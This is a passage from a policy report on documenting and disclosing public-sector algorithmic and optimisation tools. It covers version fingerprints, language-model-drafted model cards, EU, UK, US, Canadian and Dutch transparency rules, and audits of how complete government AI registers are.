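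A fingerprint is a safer way to identify a version than a name or number. It is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. An AI system may need a fingerprint that covers its instructions, settings, data sources and connected tools as well as the model, since changing any of them can alter its behaviour. Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software or running AI models, and found none that recorded such a fingerprint by default. Of the 27 platforms for running models and agents, 16 gave the configuration a version number, but a label pointing to one version could later point to a different one. The survey relied on what suppliers had published by August 2026, and platforms may since have added the feature.

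Azarang also proposes conditions for a justified release. The system released must be the one that was tested, the test results must come from that system, and someone with the authority to approve it must have done so at the right time relative to the evidence. A computer can check the order of the dates, but not whether the approver had read the results. Simple tools need much less. If the flood tool and all its inputs are in one spreadsheet, one fingerprint of that file is enough.

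A change note gives the reason for a new version. In *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture*, Huijts and Suilen (2025) describe a six-month pilot that had no settled process for changes. They ran it at Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, and gave 300 users access to AI models from several suppliers. Engineers often added new models within hours, with no documented criteria or chain of approval. This worked on a small scale, but they concluded that it would not work on a larger one.

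Huijts and Suilen recommend checking and reissuing a model's card whenever the supplier changes its terms or the model's capabilities. Their own sample card shows why somebody should check the details. It gives the release date of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 29 September 2024, but the model identifier on the same card ends in 20250929.

Version numbers and change notes don't help with data drift, because drift happens without anyone changing the model. The Government Analysis Function suggests reporting regularly to the commissioner on a model's "health". An analysis can also have an expiry date, after which nobody should use it. The flood analysis might expire when the builders' quotations do. An expiry date is crude, since prices could jump the week after sign-off, but it forces a review even if nobody has noticed a problem.

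In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) go further and argue that documents should be updated continuously from experience. They compare AI documentation with the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies have had to write under a 1970 law. These statements often served to justify projects rather than to hold agencies to their predictions. But agencies also had to respond to every public comment, which made their decisions more open. Mehta and colleagues think model cards and algorithmic impact assessments share the weaknesses of the environmental statements but not their strengths.

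Mehta and colleagues prefer Reward Reports for their changelog, but point out that these reports do not track performance on the same measures over time. They propose regular snapshots of performance, combined with users' complaints sorted by standard measures. Some sorting would be unavoidable, given that one environmental statement in 2020 drew about 59,000 comments, but it could hide the most useful complaints. In the invented Caltrans example, residents objected to diesel fumes outside the area the designers had modelled, and a list of categories written at the start might not have covered their complaint. Mehta and colleagues did not test their proposal.

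### Records drafted by language models

Keeping these records current takes time, so organisations are likely to ask language models to draft them. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one participant described colleagues who were already copying AI-generated content into their work with no traceable source.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, built a system that finds relevant passages in a model's research paper and code repository, then uses a language model to answer a set of questions from them. Human raters gave cards drafted by Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, an average score of 7.28 for completeness, compared with 1.92 for cards written by people. Accuracy scores were about equal, at 6.56 for the generated cards and 6.66 for the human-written ones. But the generated cards were typically over 4,000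 words long, which is more than a commissioner is likely to read.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. The researchers kept 2,541 of 15,727 candidates, those in which a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page all described the same model or dataset. Three small language models drafted a reference card from these sources, and larger models edited the drafts. The researchers then gave ten models, some of which had also helped make the reference cards, only the paper and asked for a card. Three language models scored a sample of 500 results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. The table gives the results for five of the ten models. Completeness is the percentage of fields filled in the reference card that are also filled in the new card.

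| Model | Model card quality | Model card completeness | Data card quality | Data card completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 4.55 | 79% | 4.30 | 70% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.28 | 22% | 4.06 | 56% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4.00 | 18% | 3.76 | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.94 | 73% | 3.72 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.38 | 49% | 3.06 | 39% |

The second row shows that documentation can score well on quality and still be incomplete. GPT-5-Mini wrote well about the things it covered but left out more than three-quarters of the fields in model cards. Across all ten models, completeness was above 70% for plain facts such as a model's details, and below 50% for ethical considerations and maintenance. The best model omitted about 21% of the fields in model cards, and also giving it the repository and web page made almost no difference.

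The scores should not be taken too literally, because language models both wrote the reference cards and did the marking. The winning model may have had an advantage, since it had helped to select the cases and find the evidence for the reference cards, and one of the three judges came from the same model family. Two human annotators rated 100 of the reference cards and found the edited versions better than the raw drafts, but their scores differed by more than half a point on average. The models tested were relatively small or cheap ones from 2025, and stronger models would probably do better.

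Zhang and colleagues advise treating generated cards as drafts for people to check. For a public decision, a language model could reasonably fill in versions, dates and file descriptions, which a reviewer can compare with the files, but people should write the reasons. If nobody recorded why councillors chose 6,000 people, a language model can only leave the field blank or invent a reason, which is much harder to spot than a blank. Gebru and colleagues' objection to automated datasheets applies here too.

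### When a language model writes the optimisation problem

A language model can also turn a written request into an optimisation problem, with an objective function, constraints and code. An everyday request rarely contains everything a solver needs, so the language model has to ask for the missing details or fill them in itself. The table shows how its choices could affect the flood tool when the budget is £10 million.

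| Request | Two ways to write it | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| "Take account of both damage and people" | A weight of £2,000 a person, or £4,000 | A and C at £2,000; B and C at £4,000 |
| "Avoid as much damage as possible. The plan should protect 6,000 people" | A firm constraint, or a penalty of £5,000 for each person below 6,000 | B and C with the constraint; A and C with the penalty |
| "Divide the money to avoid as much damage as possible" | Whole schemes only, or parts of schemes | A and C; or all of A and four-fifths of B |

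In all six cases the code could run without errors, the solver could correctly report an optimal answer, and a programmer would find no bugs. Yet nobody at the council chose a weight of £2,000, and the cabinet might not know that it had put a price on protecting a resident. These examples are invented, so they show how the problem arises but not how common it is. A human analyst could also make these choices without telling anyone, but people could at least ask the analyst why.

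The council should keep the exact request, the language model's name and version, the model's first formulation and every later change. The analyst should compare the formulation with the request and enter each number or rule that was not in the request in the assumptions log. Naming the language model as the source of an entry does not justify it, so one person still has to give a reason for each entry and another has to sign it off.

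Submitting the same request several times would also help. If the recommendations differ, the request is probably ambiguous, and the analyst should take the question back to the cabinet. Identical answers are weaker evidence that the request is clear, because they may all rest on the same unstated assumption. For the same reason, an assurer should write their own formulation from the original request before looking at the analyst's, without relying on the same language model.

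## Duties to publish, and what registers ask for

The flood council could keep every record described so far and publish none of them. Laws and government policies determine whether a resident can read them, and many tools fall outside these rules.

As of December 2026, the European Union has the most detailed documentation rules but has postponed them until at least December 2027. Rules in the UK, the US and Canada already apply, though mainly to central government. A 2017 Dutch court ruling comes closest to a duty to publish assumptions, and it applies whether or not the tool counts as AI.

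### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its main documentation duties for high-risk systems. Most are tools for uses listed in Annex III, such as school admissions, recruitment, public benefits, policing, migration and some critical infrastructure. Others are safety parts of products such as medical devices. The duties are divided between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

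The provider must write technical documentation, and *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the minimum contents. The provider must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of the different parameters, and the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions. The first of these items is closer to an objective function than anything in the model-card template. The file also includes datasheets on training data where relevant, test reports signed and dated by the responsible people, and a description of later changes.

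Much of the one-page card for optimisation tools would fit under the headings in Annex IV, but the annex has no explicit entry for each constraint, the optimality gap or the best rejected options. Providers must explain a trade-off only if it concerns technical ways of complying with the Act, such as one between accuracy and security. They need not present a choice between limiting property damage and protecting more people as a trade-off.

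The deployer's choices are a bigger gap. Suppose a company sells a planning tool to 50 councils, and each council sets its own weight for people protected. The company can truthfully write that the tool maximises a weighted score. One council's weight of £3,000 may determine which walls it builds, but nothing in Annex IV clearly requires the council to record that weight.

This file is for national authorities and notified bodies, which are organisations authorised to check certain systems before sale, and the public does not receive it. Deployers get instructions for use, which under Article 13 must help them interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, though a lawsuit over a refused benefit can easily last longer.

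The public can see most of the EU's database of high-risk systems. *Article 49* requires providers to register a system before they sell it or put it into service, and public authorities to register their use of it. Under *Annex VIII*, providers enter the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, and the instructions for use. Public authorities add summaries of their assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. There is no entry for the objective function, its weights or the assumptions, so readers of the database may not be able to find out what a system optimises, although a regulator can.

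A provider that concludes its Annex III system poses no significant risk, and is therefore not high-risk, must still register the system and name the condition it relies on. The original Act also required a short summary of the grounds, but the EU deleted this entry in July 2026. The provider must still write down its assessment, and authorities can request it. Readers of the database can therefore see which condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks its system meets that condition.

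### Which optimisation tools count as AI

These duties apply only if the software is an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are intended to clarify which software qualifies. The Commission stated in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) that they are not binding.

The guidelines exclude only those mathematical optimisation systems that improve optimisation, or that speed up or approximate well-established methods. In one example, a satellite operator uses machine learning to predict traffic and allocate power and bandwidth, and gets results similar to those of established methods. The Commission reasons that such systems do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of settled use is one sign of this.

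Elsewhere, the same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. The EU has since created a code for AI systems based on search and optimisation, which notified bodies will use to describe what they are qualified to check. An optimisation tool can therefore be AI, and the Commission accepts that no list can settle every case automatically. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, a critique by the Irish civil liberties organisation ICCL, points to another tension in the guidelines, under which an AI system's objective may consist of optimising a cost function, but systems for improving optimisation are out of scope.

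The Act's definition would probably cover only some of the earlier examples. Flint's prediction model learned from data, so it is ordinary machine learning. The flood tool is a spreadsheet that follows fixed instructions to compare eight combinations, so it is basic data processing. Boston's random search for better start times resembles what the guidelines call a classical heuristic, a method that follows predefined rules and does not learn from data. The guidelines exclude such methods from the definition. A European city could therefore use a similar tool to change the hours of 105 schools without the Act requiring any technical documentation.

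Even if an optimisation tool counts as high-risk AI, the Act's main data-quality requirements apply only to its test data when developers do not train a model. Costs, forecasts and discount rates are usually neither training data nor test data, so these requirements usually do not cover them, even though they can determine the tool's answer.

### Infrastructure systems and the delayed dates

Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the EU database directs providers of these systems to national databases instead of the EU one. Article 49 requires only registration "at national level" and does not state whether the public can read the entries. The EU database's closed section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities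 can see, is reserved for systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.

The Act treats infrastructure differently in two other ways. Under Article 27, public bodies do not have to assess how these systems affect fundamental rights before using them. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affects them, but this right does not cover infrastructure systems.

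Many planning tools will not be safety components. The EU narrowed the term in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A system used only for non-safety aspects of "performance optimisation" or efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that schedules water pumps to save electricity would therefore be exempt if the worst result of a fault were a higher bill, but not if a fault could leave a hospital without water.

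A tool like Flint's is harder to classify. Its users want to reduce a danger to health, and a bad ranking leaves children drinking from lead pipes for longer. But the tool helps plan repairs and does not control the water supply. A European water company could reasonably argue that it is or is not a safety component. If the company decided that it was not, residents might never learn that the question had come up.

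The same regulation delayed the main high-risk duties, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. The EU said it delayed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were set up late. The Act does not yet require any provider to write the Annex IV file.

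A system already in use on the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that starts using a tool in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years without the required documentation.

The articles on registration and on the right to an explanation are not in the delayed sections, but both depend on a system being high-risk, and the article that defines "high-risk" is delayed. The two articles will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

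### The UK's transparency standard

The UK has a standard form for public records of algorithmic tools. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, all government departments must use it, and so must arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. It is only recommended for the rest of the public sector, including councils.

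The UK government's guidance, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), covers a tool if it significantly influences a decision with a direct or indirect effect on the public, or if it interacts directly with the public. How a tool is used usually matters more than how complex it is. Software that turns handwriting into text is probably out of scope when archivists use it on old documents. The same software may be in scope when officials use it on application forms, because it could misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances.

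This test would suit optimisation tools much better than the EU's definition of AI does. The flood tool would easily meet it because its recommendation affects which homes get a wall. However, the council would still not have to publish a record.

A record has two tiers. Tier 1 is for the general public and explains in a few sentences what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. Tier 2 is for journalists, civil society groups and other public bodies. It names the responsible team and senior owner, and describes the model, its data, the risks, and how the tool fits into the decision. Tier 2 has no separate field for an objective function or the assumptions behind it, so a department includes them only if it chooses to.

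The guidance contains a fictional Tier 1 entry for a tool that allocates secondary school places. A parent reading it would learn that the tool takes account of family preferences, distance and special needs, but would have to look up the admissions criteria to find out which comes first.

Most teams need about three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. The guidance advises them to start during design but to publish only when they pilot or deploy the tool. This timing suits a chatbot that will run for years better than a tool that planners use once, because the record for a single-use tool might appear after they have made the decision.

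Exemptions follow the UK's freedom of information law, which lets public bodies withhold information for reasons such as law enforcement and commercial interests. The guidance recommends redacting some fields, with a brief explanation, over publishing no record at all. If nothing can be made public, it still strongly recommends completing a record for internal use. The requirement is government policy, and there is no fine for ignoring it.

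### What members of the public wanted to know

The two tiers draw heavily on *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study that the research company BritainThinks carried out for the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. BritainThinks recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds and views on technology, and 32 completed the study. Over about four weeks, participants joined three rounds of online tasks and video discussions about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. In the last round, they designed the information they would want to see.

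Few of them had known that the public sector used algorithms, though some remembered the one used for A-level results in 2020. They wanted every category of information to be available somewhere, but did not expect to read it unless something went wrong. They expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them.

Participants placed three items in the first tier: a description of the algorithm, its purpose, and how to find out more or ask a question. The second tier repeated these and added, in order of importance, data privacy, datasets, human oversight, risks, impact, commercial information and technical details. One woman over 65 said she would not be particularly interested in how an algorithm worked, but wanted the fullest information to be available to people who thought they had been treated unfairly.

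The UK standard follows these findings only in part. For tools with serious risks or effects, participants wanted the first tier to reach people directly, through signs or letters, before or when they encountered the algorithm. But Tier 1 of a government record is on a website, where people have to look for it.

The study is also weak evidence about planning tools. The sample was small and not meant to be representative, and all three examples concerned decisions about individuals. None of the categories covered what a tool optimises or what its builders had assumed. If the researchers had shown participants two flood plans and told them that a weight of £3,000 separated the plans, technical details might not have come last.

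### The US inventory and Canada's questionnaire

The White House memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), requires each US federal agency, at least once a year, to list its uses of AI, send the list to the Office of Management and Budget, and post a public version on its website. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's flood defences, is part of the Department of Defense and so appears to share the exemption.

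Agencies have further duties if a use of AI is "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to housing or public services, health, safety or critical infrastructure. This applies even if a human makes the final decision. The memo presumes that some uses are high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of infrastructure and the design of public works that would be dangerous if they failed. An official who thinks one of these uses is not high-impact must explain why in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

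Before deploying a high-impact tool, the agency must write an impact assessment. It covers the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, possible effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it. This chain of responsibility is useful, but the memo does not list weights, constraints or rejected options among the assessment's contents, or require agencies to publish the whole assessment.

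Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would increase risk overall or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must normally also publish a summary of each waiver. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

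The memo's definition of AI excludes systems that follow only human-defined rules, but it does not exclude any system for being technically simple. It would therefore cover a federal version of Flint's prediction model, but might not cover a solver with a handwritten objective and constraints, even though people need to know about the solver's objective just as much.

Canada's main instrument is the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. It applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions, except national security systems. It covers statistical models and simple rules as well as machine learning. Before using a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results.

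The assessment is a scored questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on steps to reduce it. The risk answers produce a raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, it can deduct 15% of that score. The result places the system in one of four levels. For example, a raw score of 56% of the maximum falls in level III (51% to 75%), but the deduction lowers it to 47.6%, which is level II.

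Duties increase with the level. From level II, the department must obtain a peer review and publish at least a plain-language summary of it. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. The scoring therefore involves value choices, including the 15%, but anyone can look them up.

In November 2025 the Canadian government also published its first federal AI register, which briefly describes systems across departments. It includes tools that the directive does not cover because they do not support administrative decisions. Each entry is far shorter than the questionnaire, which already gave visa applicants too little detail.

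### The Dutch ruling on AERIUS

Dutch courts established a different kind of duty. Nitrogen compounds from manure and exhaust fumes settle on heaths and bogs and damage the plants there. In 2015 the government began a programme to reduce this pollution while still allowing farms, roads and factories to expand. Authorities relied on AERIUS, government software that calculates how much nitrogen a project would deposit on protected nature areas. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms, partly because they could not properly check the calculations.

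In an interim ruling on 17 May 2017, the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, reasoned that a permit based on AERIUS is partly the product of an automated process. The result depends on the choices, data and assumptions in that process. People who do not know these cannot tell how the authority reached its decision, so they face the authority in court on unequal terms.

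To prevent this, the court required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions fully, in good time and on their own initiative. It said the disclosure must be enough for people to assess the material, or have somebody assess it for them, and to dispute it with reasons. Otherwise people have no real legal protection, and judges cannot properly review the decision.

This duty goes further than a register entry in several ways. The authority must act on its own initiative, so an objector does not have to file an information request and wait while the deadline for an appeal passes. The duty also covers choices, so a list of datasets is not enough. Outsiders must be able to dispute the material, so a reader-friendly summary would be inadequate if an expert could not use it to find a mistake. Under the same standard, Hertfordshire would have to give the reason for the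 0.5°C salting threshold as well as the number.

The ruling also does not depend on what counts as AI. AERIUS calculates how pollution spreads and settles, which does not require machine learning. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would probably fall outside the AI Act, yet its assumptions could determine whether a farmer got a permit.

The duty arose in a dispute about one tool, but in 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to automated property valuations, which affect how much tax people pay. People still enforce the duty by challenging a decision, so it is less useful to a resident who has no standing to sue or no money for an expert.

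The nitrogen programme later failed because of one of its assumptions. Authorities had granted permits partly because they expected future improvements to nature. In May 2019, after a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, the Council of State held that they could not rely on benefits that were still uncertain. The decision rested on nature protection law, not on poor records, but it shows how much can depend on an assumption that objectors can find and dispute.

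### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Content | Audience | Main exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | High-risk AI, from December 2027 at the earliest | Design choices, assumptions, what the system optimises for, tests and changes | Authorities and notified bodies | Software outside the definition of AI; uses that are not high-risk | Fines of up to €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover; each country decides whether public bodies can be fined |
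| EU database | Uses listed in Annex III | Purpose, inputs, operating logic, summaries of impact assessments | The public | National registration for infrastructure; closed section for policing and migration | As above |
| UK standard | Significant influence on a decision affecting the public, or direct contact with the public | Summary in Tier 1; ownership, decision process, model, data and risks in Tier 2 | The public, then specialists | Based on freedom of information law; voluntary for councils | No fine |
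| US memo M-25-21 | Federal use of AI, with more duties if high-impact | Yearly inventory; impact assessment for high-impact uses | The public for the inventory; mainly officials for the assessment | Defense and intelligence for the inventory; national security systems; waivers | The agency must stop non-compliant high-impact use |
| Canadian directive | Federal automation of administrative decisions | Scored questionnaire and, from level II, peer review | The public | National security systems | Internal government measures, with no fine |
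| Dutch AERIUS ruling | Decisions that rest on the tool's calculations | Choices, data and assumptions | Affected people, their experts and the court | None set out in the ruling | A court can overturn the decision |

The EU will have the heaviest fines, but mostly for failures in documents the public cannot read. The Dutch duty carries no fine. For a public authority, a court overturning a permit may still be a more serious threat than a fine, because the authority then has to make the decision again.

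### When secrecy is justified

The most familiar reason for withholding details is that people could use them to game the tool. If a tax agency publishes the exact sum that triggers a fraud check, fraudsters will claim slightly less to avoid the check. The UK guidance advises officials to be careful with technical detail in such cases but to consider publishing how the tool fits into the wider decision. An agency could disclose that software selects returns for checking, that a person reviews each one, and how often the checks find fraud, without revealing the threshold.

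The risk that people will game a published formula depends on how easily they can change what the tool measures. It is higher for a fraud tool that relies on numbers people enter on a form than for a flood tool that relies on the height of a river. But a landowner who knows that the flood tool also counts property damage might submit an inflated valuation. The council can deal with that by checking valuations. Hiding the formula would also hide it from residents whose cheaper homes count for less in it.

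According to the UK guidance, obscurity is a weak defence against cyber attacks, and if a general description of a tool puts it at risk, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway. This argument is persuasive for software, which engineers can often repair quickly, but less so for physical infrastructure. A list of electricity substations ranked by how many homes would lose power if each failed would help a saboteur, and no operator could rebuild the network quickly. An operator can still publish the objective, the weights and the method, and show the ranked list only to a regulator.

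Suppliers may object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. The UK standard calls for only general information, and its guidance suggests taking a worried supplier through the questions one by one. A better answer for an optimisation tool is that the supplier may own the search method, but the goal, weights and policy constraints usually come from the public body. The flood council, for example, could publish its weight of £3,000 a person without revealing any of the supplier's code.

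Contracts can settle access to proprietary software in advance. Canada's directive requires departments that use such software to secure the right to access it, test it and let outsiders audit it where necessary. A department that asks for these rights after signing has much less bargaining power.

The usual compromise is tiered access. The public gets a summary, accredited researchers or auditors get more, and a regulator or court can see everything. The EU's scheme works roughly like this, with a public database and a fuller file for authorities. A closed tier is useful only if its readers have the time, skill and power to act on what they find. Residents have to trust those readers, and cannot use the hidden material in their own objections.

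Officials also tend to judge their own claims to secrecy. A redaction log would make abuse harder. For each withheld item, it would list the type of information, the harm officials expect from disclosure, who approved the redaction and a date for reconsidering it. If the flood council withheld the location of a pumping station, an auditor could use the log to check that the council had not also withheld the weight.

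## How complete public records are

Officials could use a redaction log to explain the gaps they leave in a public record on purpose, but most gaps come with no explanation. The tool may be missing from the register, the form may have no field for what a reader wants to know, or the agency may have left the field blank.

Many governments have no central register. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) cites a survey by the OECD, an international organisation of mostly rich countries. Of the 36 countries surveyed, 35 used AI in at least one area of government. Only three reported a repository that agencies had to contribute to, and another ten reported voluntary ones.

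### Fields left out and fields left blank

Das and Guha searched for registers in June and July 2026. They collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries from 14 national registers and two international catalogues. Each source had its own form, so they matched the questions to 23 common fields. For example, they treated "human review required" and "human intervention" as the same field.

All 16 sources had fields for the tool's name and the responsible organisation. Fifteen had a field for the type of technology, and 14 had fields for a description and for the stage the tool had reached, such as pilot or full operation. Far fewer had fields that would help someone challenge a decision.

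| Field | Sources with this field |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | US |
| Risks | Netherlands, US |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| External evaluation | France, US |

The count for risks looks slightly low, because the second tier of the UK's standard also includes them. None of the 23 fields covers an objective function, its weights or the assumptions behind it. An agency could therefore complete every field for a tool like the flood planner without disclosing that it valued each person protected at £3,000.

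Das and Guha call it a structural omission when a form has no field for a piece of information, and a reporting omission when the field exists but is left blank. An agency can fill in a blank field right away, but only the body that designs the form can add a missing one, such as a field for appeals.

In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) found both unfilled and missing fields when they audited two German platforms against a checklist drawn from a 2025 proposal for a national register. The federal government's Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (marketplace of AI possibilities) has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system the researchers examined, and no agency had given a reason. The Plattform Lernende Systeme, which presents AI projects from research and industry, has no such fields. Citizens can't learn about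 the assessments from either platform, though an empty field may prompt them to ask the agency.

Completion rates are misleading unless readers also know how many fields a form has, because a government could reach 100% by removing the questions its agencies find difficult. Argentina's register was 100% complete, but it had only five of the 23 fields. The US inventory had 21, and on average each field was filled in for only 54.9% of entries. At that rate, a US entry to which all 21 fields applied would contain 11 or 12 answers, more than twice as many as an Argentine entry.

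### Tools that never reach the register

Calculating the share of tools a register covers requires an independent count of the tools in use, which is rarely available. Das and Guha instead compared national registers with the international catalogues. They used names, organisations, web addresses and descriptions to find 490 possible matches, checked each by hand and confirmed 81. The table gives the results for the four countries they compared with Public Sector Tech Watch, the larger catalogue.

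| Country | Records in the national register | Records in Public Sector Tech Watch | Confirmed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 |
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 |

The UK's two lists have only six tools in common. This does not prove that the government's list is missing the other 129, because the lists have different rules for inclusion, British councils do not have to publish records, and the researchers may have missed some matches where the same tool had two names. Still, a journalist who searched only the government's list would not find most of the tools in the catalogue.

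In the British records, more than 99% of the fields that Das and Guha compared have answers, so any serious gap is more likely to be in the tools that have no record. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI website, reports that there are 125 records and that the government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool it had identified in departments as of March 2025. That was real progress, but the target did not cover arm's-length bodies or tools that nobody had identified.

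In February 2026 the minister Ian Murray answered a parliamentary question about whether the science and technology department kept, or planned to keep, a register of AI systems across government. He pointed to the transparency standard, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The standard does not cover every use of AI, so the number of records does not show how much AI the government uses.

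Public registers omit some of the tools that people would most want to question. The German marketplace, in which participation is voluntary, lists about 320 systems that agencies are using, planning or retiring. Peljto and colleagues found no entries from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI. They cite earlier research that found the first registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They also cite a 2024 study by Esther Nieuwenhuizen, which found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing.

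### Counting compliance in Australia

Since February 2025, most Australian federal agencies have had to publish an AI transparency statement, a short web page on how they use and govern AI. Two research teams tried to find out how many had done so.

For *AI Transparency in Practice* (2026), Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair began searching for the statements in August 2025, six months after the deadline. They could find no public list of the statements or of the agencies that had to publish one. In November the Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, sent them a list of 92 bodies and said all had complied. One of the 92 had ceased operations in 2014, and the researchers could find neither a website nor a statement for it.

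The researchers eventually collected 110 statements, some of them voluntary. They could find no statement for 30 bodies that the policy might cover, including the Reserve Bank and the National Disability Insurance Agency. They do not claim that all 30 broke the rules. The Australian Human Rights Commission, for example, may be exempt to protect its independence.

Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, made their own list of 173 eligible bodies and, in November 2025, found statements for 101 of them (58%). That figure is probably too low, because some small bodies rely on a larger department's computer systems and policies, and its statement may cover them too. The gap between 58% and the government's 100% comes largely from disagreement over which bodies the policy binds. Weatherall and colleagues recommend publishing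 a single list of the bodies that must comply, with links to their statements, which would resolve most of that disagreement with little effort.

### Answers with little information

A full record can still be uninformative. Weatherall and colleagues read all 110 statements and found many cases of what they call "literal compliance". The Australian standard requires agencies to identify any AI that the public may deal with directly, or that may significantly affect people, "without human review". Nineteen statements repeated or paraphrased this wording to say the agency had no such uses.

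A reader cannot tell from the Treasury's statement whether the public never encounters its AI, the effects are minor, or a person checks every output. Weatherall and colleagues partly blame the standard for such ambiguity because it combines several questions in one, and they recommend asking them separately.

Other statements left out required information. Fourteen did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from agencies that were using AI. Five were so vague that the researchers could not tell whether the agency used AI at all. Some agencies did much better. IP Australia, which handles patents and trade marks, explained that it had a fully automated tool for checking trade marks, which the public used directly.

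Pan and colleagues found information on monitoring measures in 92% of statements, while Weatherall and colleagues concluded that very few set out how the agency monitors or evaluates its AI. These findings can both be right, because Pan and colleagues counted any sentence on the subject, however general. The completion rates in Das and Guha's study have the same weakness, since a field counts as complete whatever the agency writes in it.

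Pan and colleagues also measured how much space agencies gave each subject. The average statement had about eight passages on compliance with rules and fewer than two on effects on the public. The median length was only 498 words, but the text scored at college level on a readability formula. Agencies were evidently writing more for their supervisors than for the people their tools affect.

Optimisation tools may not appear in these statements. The Australian Taxation Office does not count rules-based analytics as AI, and Pan and colleagues found the same exclusion across the statements. They point out that the exclusion could cover a model that learned its rules from data, if developers later fixed those rules, even though flaws in the data would still affect the results. A solver with a handwritten objective function would probably be excluded too.

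### Three years of the US inventory

Most studies of registers examine them at a single point in time. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, followed the US inventory through its 2023, 2024 and 2025 releases. The inventory grew from 710 entries to 2,133 and then 3,611, while the form went from 10 fields to 62 and then 36.

The growth in listings is an unreliable measure of how much agencies' use of AI increased, because the rules on what to list also changed. In 2025, for example, agencies reported commercial AI for common office tasks in a separate file. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the form had no questions about what data each use involved or who oversaw it.

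The researchers first had to work out which entries described the same use of AI. The 2024 file had no identifiers, and the identifiers in the other two years had different formats. They matched entries with identical identifiers or nearly identical titles, then used software to propose further pairs with similar titles, descriptions and offices. One researcher reviewed the most likely pairs by hand. They linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, about 62% of the 2024 entries. Agencies may have dropped, renamed or merged the rest, and the public has no reliable way to find out what happened to them.

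In 2024, agencies labelled a use "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if it could seriously affect people's rights or safety. In 2025, the White House merged the two labels into "high-impact", with a definition based on the same kinds of effects. Of 272 linked uses that had carried either label, 44 fell outside the new category, so agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them.

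Some of these changes may have been correct, but the inventory rarely contains enough information to judge. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 directly to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. They moved the other 16 to a category for uses that are presumed high-impact but that the agency has decided are not, which requires a written reason. This category had 110 entries across the whole inventory, and all 32 from the Department of Justice gave the same one-sentence reason, which restated the official definition.

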